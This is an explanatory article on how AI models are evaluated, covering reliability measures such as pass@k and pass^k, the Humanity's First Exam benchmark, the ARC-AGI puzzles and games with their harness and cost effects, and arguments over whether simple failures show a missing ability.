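Bhatia trained a small network of the same general type as ChatGPT's from scratch, only on solved puzzles. Its vocabulary had 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a mark for "solved". A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Each solution became one line of training text, with 16 tokens for the starting board followed by the tiles to move, in order. The network learned to predict the next token.

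It then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In a test on 3,000 of them, it matched the teacher's moves exactly on 2,996, solved two another way and failed two. It can't have memorized these answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them. One solution took 88 moves.

Bhatia next gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to produce the "solved" mark. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

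The training set explains the failure. Random boards are almost always thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none that close. Every training solution did pass through nearly solved positions, but the text recorded only the moves, so the network never saw those positions written out as starting boards. It had learned what the teacher does with a scrambled board, which was enough for almost any random board.

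A person who could solve the hard boards would find the easy ones trivial, because people usually learn the puzzle by understanding the goal. For this network, a board was easy if it resembled the training boards, however many moves it took. Resemblance to training data may also explain why the larger models succeeded with 197 river crossings and failed with 11, although nobody outside the companies can check what that data contained.

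The comparison with commercial models is limited because Bhatia's network had one narrow source of data and could not write out reasoning before it moved. A commercial model learns from a vast range of text and can check a board against the goal before it answers. Adding some nearly solved boards to the million would probably have repaired this particular failure, but a developer would first have had to know about it. A test on random boards, on which the network scored 99.9%, would almost never have revealed it.

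## Getting an easy question right every time

A language model may give different answers to the same question because the software picks each token partly at random. Switching off the random choice doesn't make the model fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that results also vary with tiny rounding differences in the network's arithmetic, which depend partly on how busy the server is.

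Two different kinds of model can score 97% when each question is asked only once. One answers the same 97% of the questions correctly every time and always fails the rest. The other has a 3% chance of answering any given question wrong. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask each question several times.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarize repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. Pass@k suits programming problems, where an automatic test can pick the working program out of several. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks where nobody picks out the good attempt. The benchmark has a model handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline.

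If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

| Chance of being right on one attempt | At least one of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 98% |

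By the first measure, a model that is right 60% of the time looks almost as good as one that is right 99.9% of the time.

The formulas apply to one question. For a whole test, researchers estimate each question separately and average the results, and that average can be much higher than the result of applying the formula to the test's overall success rate. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been 2%. It must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and unreliable on others.

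### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, the source of the question about steaming mugs, on November 24, 2026. Kelly and colleagues designed it to measure how consistently models answer elementary questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include a picture and 228 are text only. The exam covers 20 skills, such as counting objects, doing simple sums and following an instruction about the format of an answer.

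Besides the mug question, the published examples include a picture of a neon sign, where the task is to name the color of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A model has to read five words, find the right letter in each and name its color, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

On the main score, a model succeeds on a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. The score builds on pass^k, and Yao and colleagues' formula for pass^k can use all six samples. If five of the six are right, five of the 15 ways to choose four samples avoid the wrong answer, so the prompt's estimated pass^4 is one third.

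Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Small differences in rank mean little, because a score of 92.4% on 136 families has a margin of error of up to four or five points either way.

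A family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong, so a family score of 92.4% is easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra got about one in 45 single answers wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the score as the best model getting one easy question in thirteen wrong, but one in thirteen is the share of families it failed.

The two scores together also imply that the model's mistakes were concentrated in a small number of families. If it had the same 97.8% chance of being right on every prompt, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. The shortfall is equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families. If all the mistakes fell in those ten, the model would be wrong on roughly 29% of attempts there and right on every attempt in the rest.

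How the errors are distributed affects how well asking three times and taking the majority answer would remove them. If they were spread evenly over all the prompts, the error rate would fall from 2.2% to about 0.1%. If they are concentrated in ten families of prompts, each with a 29% error rate, the overall rate would fall only to about 1.5%. The real distribution is probably less tidy than this.

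All of the top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer to one of the four variants is enough, a model could score 100% while failing a particular variant every time, so the score wouldn't show that these models have every ability the exam tests and merely use it inconsistently. The weaker models' scores suggest that the rule is this lenient. The model that got everything right in only 18.6% of families still scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4.

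### Questions chosen because models fail them

The researchers began with widely shared social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts, used the trial to distinguish 23 skills, and wrote new seed questions for each skill. Each seed had to test only one skill, be simple to explain, be solvable by people without special knowledge, and have "shock value", the paper's term for being surprising when a leading model gets it wrong.

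In May and June 2026, the researchers also ran each candidate four times on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. They kept a candidate only if at least one model made a mistake, which left 321 seeds that met all the requirements. The final exam uses 136 families.

A question needed only one mistake in 20 attempts to get into the exam. Even if all five models had a 98% chance of answering it correctly, it had about a one-in-three chance of getting in. But the rule removes nearly all the questions that models practically never get wrong, and these may be the great majority of the easy questions people ask. Suppose models are always right on nine-tenths of easy questions, and the exam draws only on the remaining tenth. A 3% error rate on the exam would then mean a 0.3% error rate on easy questions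 in general. The true share could be higher or lower than this invented tenth, so nobody can convert the exam's results into an everyday error rate.

The selection is at least less direct than in SaliTrap, the benchmark of impossible plans, which selected questions that the eventual top scorers had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the five models used to choose the seeds. Its errors are on questions that earlier models had got wrong, and it may share some weaknesses with those models.

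Choosing questions because models fail them will also make later versions of the exam hard to compare with this one. Google DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. It expects the winning entries to shape future versions. If each version replaces solved questions with newly discovered failures, scores could stay level for years even as models improve.

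People also make mistakes on the exam. Faisal reports that for each seed in the final set, at least three of the four human raters answered correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds, more than a third of the seeds received one wrong answer. The best models score higher than the raters on a single attempt, although the models also answered the variants. Some of the human errors may come from haste, and others from questions with more than one defensible answer.

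The raters' figure isn't comparable to the family scores because it is for single attempts. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly, would get 16 out of 16 in only about 21% of families. Real people would probably do better, since their mistakes would also cluster on the trickier questions, and someone who has counted the mugs once will remember the answer. To show that models are less consistent than people on these questions, an experiment would need to have the same person answer each one several times, with enough time in between to forget.

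### Mistakes in looking

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. According to Rojas, the two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The share of visual errors is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include a picture, but models also made mistakes about twice as often on those prompts as on text-only ones.

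Kelly and colleagues also found that additional reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors involving text and symbols. A likely reason is that spelling out a word puts its letters into the text, whereas a written description of a picture can contain only what the network has extracted from it. If the network has registered two overlapping mugs as one, a longer description will probably repeat the mistake. A model that could run code might enlarge part of the picture and process it again. The exam did not allow this, so its results may understate how well models perform in products with such tools.

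Other evidence suggests that the weakness is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has a test in which a model must find the mistake in a photograph of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Finding a bracket that faces the wrong way requires spatial judgment, and many of the errors on the exam are failures of that kind of judgment. But 80% is still far below the consistency the exam requires, and the furniture score doesn't measure whether a model finds the same mistake each time it sees the same photograph.

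### What a rare mistake costs

An error rate of one in thirty does little harm in conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to count the mugs in a photograph can see when the answer is wrong, and asking again takes a few seconds.

Now suppose a company has a model read the totals from 3,000 photographed receipts a month and pay the claims automatically. At the same error rate, it gets 100 wrong. Nobody knows which 100, so finding them means checking all 3,000, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. The model's ability to read receipts is the same in both cases, but here no one looks at the answer before it takes effect. If each claim took several steps, errors could also compound from one step to the next, as they do in long puzzles.

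Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between helping a person and replacing one. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the assistants were still unreliable, because they reviewed the code before using it. An agent (a model that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as writing text) that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Forecasters who define AGI by paid work therefore need to know how often a model succeeds without supervision, which pass@k does not measure.

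The company could avoid most of the checking if the model could identify the receipts it had probably misread. Rabanser and colleagues tested this ability by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, average confidence had come much closer to the actual success rate. That alone doesn't help the company much, because a model that reported 97% confidence on every receipt would be right on average but wouldn't show which receipts to check. The company needs confidence to be higher on successes than on failures. Newer models had generally improved at this in customer service. On GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, they had not noticeably improved, and some of the most recent had become worse.

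### Consistency on longer tasks

The same study gives broader evidence about repeated runs from 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times. The study left out the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answers in the key.

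Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their overall reliability score combines how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it tolerates technical faults and rewording, and how well its confidence predicts success. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many still did worse when the same instructions were paraphrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

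The way they measure consistency makes the conclusion look worse than it is for forecasters. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times in five is far more useful, but its score has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Models will pass through this stage as they learn to do hard tasks, so consistency can stay flat while they improve rapidly. Small models' high scores may also come from failing the same tasks every time.

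Pass^k doesn't have this flaw, because it counts only successes. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap on that measure too, between what agents could do at least once and what they could do on every run. Their tasks are much harder than counting mugs, and their models are older than the leaders on *Humanity's First Exam*, so the size of the gap is a poor predictor of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

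## Learning an unfamiliar task from scratch

Developers can train a model for almost any task they know about, so François Chollet tests how efficiently a system learns new tasks rather than what it can already do. Such a test must use tasks that nobody could have practiced and measure how much experience a system needs to learn them.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task from scratch. He published the first set in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, has released two more.

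### Two sets of grid puzzles

In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed outline. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers don't help. The puzzles require only basic notions, such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the latest version.

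Language models made little progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

The foundation released version 2 in March 2025. Its puzzles follow rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes to solve each one. The best entry in that year's competition, which restricts computing power, solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Systems built on commercial models soon did much better. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to solve 75% of the public puzzles, which The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes as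 well above human level. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on the foundation's own test in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*). In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize with a system that scored 91.25% offline (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

The foundation doubts that these later scores reflect learning alone. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a version 2 puzzle as rows of numbers, without mentioning colors or the name ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is ARC-AGI's color code. It must have seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. A developer can prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without having them. It can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the model's solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Each hidden puzzle will then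 closely resemble some the model has practiced. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. The color code is good evidence that Gemini knew the format, but it doesn't show how much practice the model had.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win.

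The player therefore has to try actions, see what they change, and work out the rules from the results. They also have to guess the goal, plan how to reach it, and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. In a public game called tu93, for example, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, but isn't told at the start which shape they control, that some of the other shapes are guards, or what counts as winning.

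Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules the player has learned so far. The designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid copying existing games. They also ran programs that press keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the introductory levels can be easier.

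To limit contamination, the foundation published only 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have very different rules, so practice on the public set should help less than it did in earlier versions.

### Scoring by action efficiency

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on whether they finish. An action is a move that reaches the game. Reasoning between moves is free, however long it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

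(h / a)².

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1%, because the foundation squares the ratio of human actions to model actions to penalize blind trial and error. A model that doesn't complete a level scores nothing for it. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which makes little difference because a slower solution would score less than 4%.

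Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, which can make up for a weaker result on another, but it can't score more than 100% on a game.

The foundation ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they took and uses the median person's count as the baseline. It originally used the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky choice early in a level could then set a baseline that good players could not match.

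### What "humans score 100%" means

The human data come from sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, members of the public whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles. Together they tried 414 candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and each person received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30.

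About ten people tried each game proposed for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them had completed every level, and returned the other games to their designers. It then launched the benchmark in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

According to the foundation's figures for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35, although nine of the 14 completed at least seven of its nine levels. The hidden games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same public recordings that the average tester would have scored 48% under the foundation's formula.

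The 100% means that every game is solvable, since at least two people solved each one on their first try, and that the formula gives 100% to a player who completes every level in the median number of actions. That player is a composite of many people. Each level's median excludes anyone who gave up on it, so on the hardest levels the baseline comes from the most able or persistent players.

The 42% figure may also understate people's ability. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit, so many players gave up. A $5 bonus gives them little reason to keep going when the next game might be easier, though the foundation had already excluded people who rushed through the games without trying. Overall, a group of ten ordinary adults will nearly always include someone who can learn one of these games in a few minutes, but any one of them may well not finish it.

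### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In May, the foundation examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored under 1%, and found three recurring errors in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score.

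The foundation has reported scores from two harnesses. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses each company's own features for keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next. The table gives scores on hidden games. Several of the later Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's December announcement.

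| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

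GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match people by the foundation's measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Provider Adapter with the model at its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that models able to finish the games would still need much more exploration than people. Instead, it found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

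Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It wrote down the state of the game in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a game with sliding mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for the colors of the parts. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs to find paths through the maze in tu93 and predict the patrols.

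### Reasoning, memory or the conditions of the test

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. In a game of several hundred moves, the choice of what to resend matters a great deal.

OpenAI looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, to summarize the earlier part (compaction). With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

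The foundation's later tests of Astra show the same effect on hidden games. The dollar figures are the price of a complete run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
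| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did at its best in the Standard harness. Astra could therefore work out the games, but in the Standard harness it had trouble carrying what it had worked out from one move to the next.

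The same cause may explain an odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. With private reasoning off, a model may put more of its thinking into its visible reply, which this harness keeps. This is only a guess, since the foundation doesn't offer an explanation, but it would fit the way some models spell out a word in their answers when reasoning is off.

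Poor memory can't explain all the earlier failures, however. Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even with reasoning retained and compaction on, while Astra scored nearly 100% on the hidden ones a few weeks later. Scores in the Standard harness also rose steeply from model to model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credited stronger logical reasoning for Opus 5's jump to 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 recognized objects and how they worked together, passed some early levels and then committed to the wrong sub-goal. A better memory might help a model notice such a mistake, but choosing the goal requires reasoning.

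The same models scored far higher when other researchers gave them a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. In July this harness scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test a few weeks before. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the new ones are for the public games, which anyone designing a harness can study. Zeng and colleagues also replayed the games with low scores, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Even so, models that looked almost helpless in the spring and early summer could evidently do most of the reasoning if people told them how to approach it.

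Such methods don't always carry over to other games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. The model could therefore read the grid and operate the controls, so the test's format hadn't caused the 0% score. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, which shows why the foundation is reluctant to treat scores from special harnesses as progress toward AGI.

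Later harnesses have also succeeded on hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tests ideas about a game with short batches of moves, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition without training on the test games. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.6%. These agents were built for ARC-AGI-3, though, so part of their success is due to designers who knew what kind of test was coming.

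Chollet's rule excludes harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. It allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). The Provider Adapter is fair by that rule, and it is also closer to the conditions of the human test. The people in San Francisco had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With the Standard harness, a model loses its earlier thoughts unless it writes them down.

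The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with them. It now publishes both scores. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but these scores aren't comparable because they came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

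### What a run costs

Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. Its run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. The foundation estimates that it paid people about $13 for one attempt at one game.

The human cost per game also needs adjusting. It is the $115 session fee divided by about nine games, including those people failed to finish, and it leaves out the $5 bonus. If people finish 42% of the games they start, as they did in the public set, a finished game costs about $35, including the bonus. Astra was then roughly ten times as expensive as a person, not 26 times. The ratio for the hidden games is probably lower still, since people would finish fewer of them.

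The fee mostly pays someone to come to a testing center, and the model's bill is what OpenAI charges its customers, so neither price measures the effort of solving a game. The foundation also calculates that a human brain would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. That figure can fairly be compared with the cost of the electricity Astra used, but not with Astra's price, which also covers chips, staff and profit.

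In both harnesses, Astra's runs cost the least at the setting with the most reasoning per move, probably because a model that understands the game needs fewer moves. Costs also depend heavily on the system. An agent called Tycho, which keeps one long conversation per game, completed all 25 public games in July for $2,986, or about $120 each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Frieder's agent ran for nine hours on its one graphics card.

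### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

When ARC Prize published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra closed the gap with human players, the foundation said it was still not claiming that the model was AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

The foundation's reasons are that the games all have the same narrow format, that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that every level has a goal a program can recognize. Much of what people learn to do outside games is less predictable, and often nobody can say for certain when they have succeeded. The foundation still regards Astra as a major advance in dealing with unfamiliar situations.

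Chollet's definition takes account of all of a system's experience, including its training, whereas action efficiency counts only the moves within a game. In April the foundation warned that developers could train models on large numbers of games that imitate those in the test, much as it believes they did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation didn't discuss in its report on Astra whether OpenAI had done this. If OpenAI had, Astra's low action counts would partly reflect practice on similar games, and it would be wrong to compare them with those of a person who had never played anything similar.

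The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

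## Does failing a simple task show that an ability is missing?

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game and 97.1% on the same variant with a harness from Duke University. Anyone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model was unable to work out the game. Sceptics who argue from a simple failure to the absence of general intelligence rely on an inference of this kind, which is easier to check when every step is written down:

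1. The model fails a task, T.
2. Anything with ability A would pass T.
3. So the model lacks A.
4. A is necessary for general intelligence.
5. So the model is not generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts 1, 2 and 4 has to accept 3 and 5. Most of the dispute is about premise 2.

### Failures as evidence

Even premise 1, that the model failed, can be wrong, because somebody has to decide which answers are right. In a 2024 study by Vittoria Dentella, Gary Marcus and three colleagues, language models did worse than people at understanding short English statements. In one item, Molly sees Mary hugging John, Mary also hugs Molly, and the question is whether Molly hugged John. A model replied that the context didn't contain enough information to tell, but the researchers expected "no" and marked the reply wrong.

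Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, had about 350 people re-judge 840 of the models' written answers. At least 80% of the judges agreed that 191 answers the original study had marked wrong were right, and that 54 it had marked right were wrong. If those corrections are right, the models' score rises by 16 percentage points. On more than a third of the answers, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed, so the questions were less simple than they looked.

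Premise 2 is hardly ever true as written, since people who have an ability sometimes fail tasks that require it. A weaker version, that anything with A would usually pass T, is more plausible. But then a failure is only evidence that A is missing, and its strength depends on how often those with A fail. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 50% chance of having A, and systems without A fail T 95% of the time. One failure lowers that chance to 5% if systems with A fail T 5% of the time, but only to 34% if they fail it half the time.

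Failures that circulate online are even weaker evidence, because people look for them and post the ones they find. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each easy question wrong, independently of the others, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one of 200 wrong.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has made a slip. The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, despite knowing the grammar, because the sentence overloads their working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

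People can also get the bat-and-ball question wrong even though they can add. Most who make the mistake can see that a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat come to $1.20, not the $1.10 in the question, and will correct themselves once they check.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. So psychologists tested them with puppet shows, which require only looking. The babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

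Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to Nim, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Without tests that can show an ability is missing, any failure could be excused by blaming some obstacle.

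Firestone recommends testing people and machines under the same conditions, either by giving the machine human limits or by giving people the machine's limits. Where that is impossible, he recommends giving each a task suited to it. One of his examples is an image-recognition network that confidently labeled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The network could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people in an experiment chose among labels from the same list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a low standard, but the result makes the network's answer seem less bizarre.

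One difference remained after this treatment. Researchers trained nine image networks of the 2010s to judge how two shapes were related. The networks easily learned to tell whether the shapes were touching, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. Firestone considers this a deep difference because there were only two possible answers and the shapes were easy to see. The result is old and covers one type of network, but his argument is much better than pointing to a strange mistake.

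### Puzzle sentences, with and without rereading

Rakshit and colleagues suspected that the study by Dentella, Marcus and colleagues had also overstated how well people do. People in that study answered 90% of the questions correctly, but they could look back at the statements. Rakshit and colleagues gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and question together, and the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, gives exact scores for some of the models.

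| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, statement still visible | 85% |
| People, statement gone | 73% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison in which people can't reread, because listeners can't replay what they hear. But a language model has the whole text available when it answers, so people who can reread are in the more similar position. Those people beat every model in the original study, including GPT-4. The claim that these older models understand the puzzles as well as people therefore depends on which condition one thinks is fair. For the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5, the claim holds either way, because they beat people in both conditions.

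People and the weaker models also found the same items hard. Two-fifths of the questions were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing. If Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The expected answer is "no", because nothing in the text states she was, but a sensible reader may assume that Alice kissed her back.

The researchers then compared the probabilities that one model, Llama-2-70B, gave to "yes" and "no" after each item. The correct answer was more probable on every item, although the model had done much worse when the original study asked it to reply. As with the babies at the puppet show, a less demanding measure revealed knowledge that was not apparent from the usual behavior.

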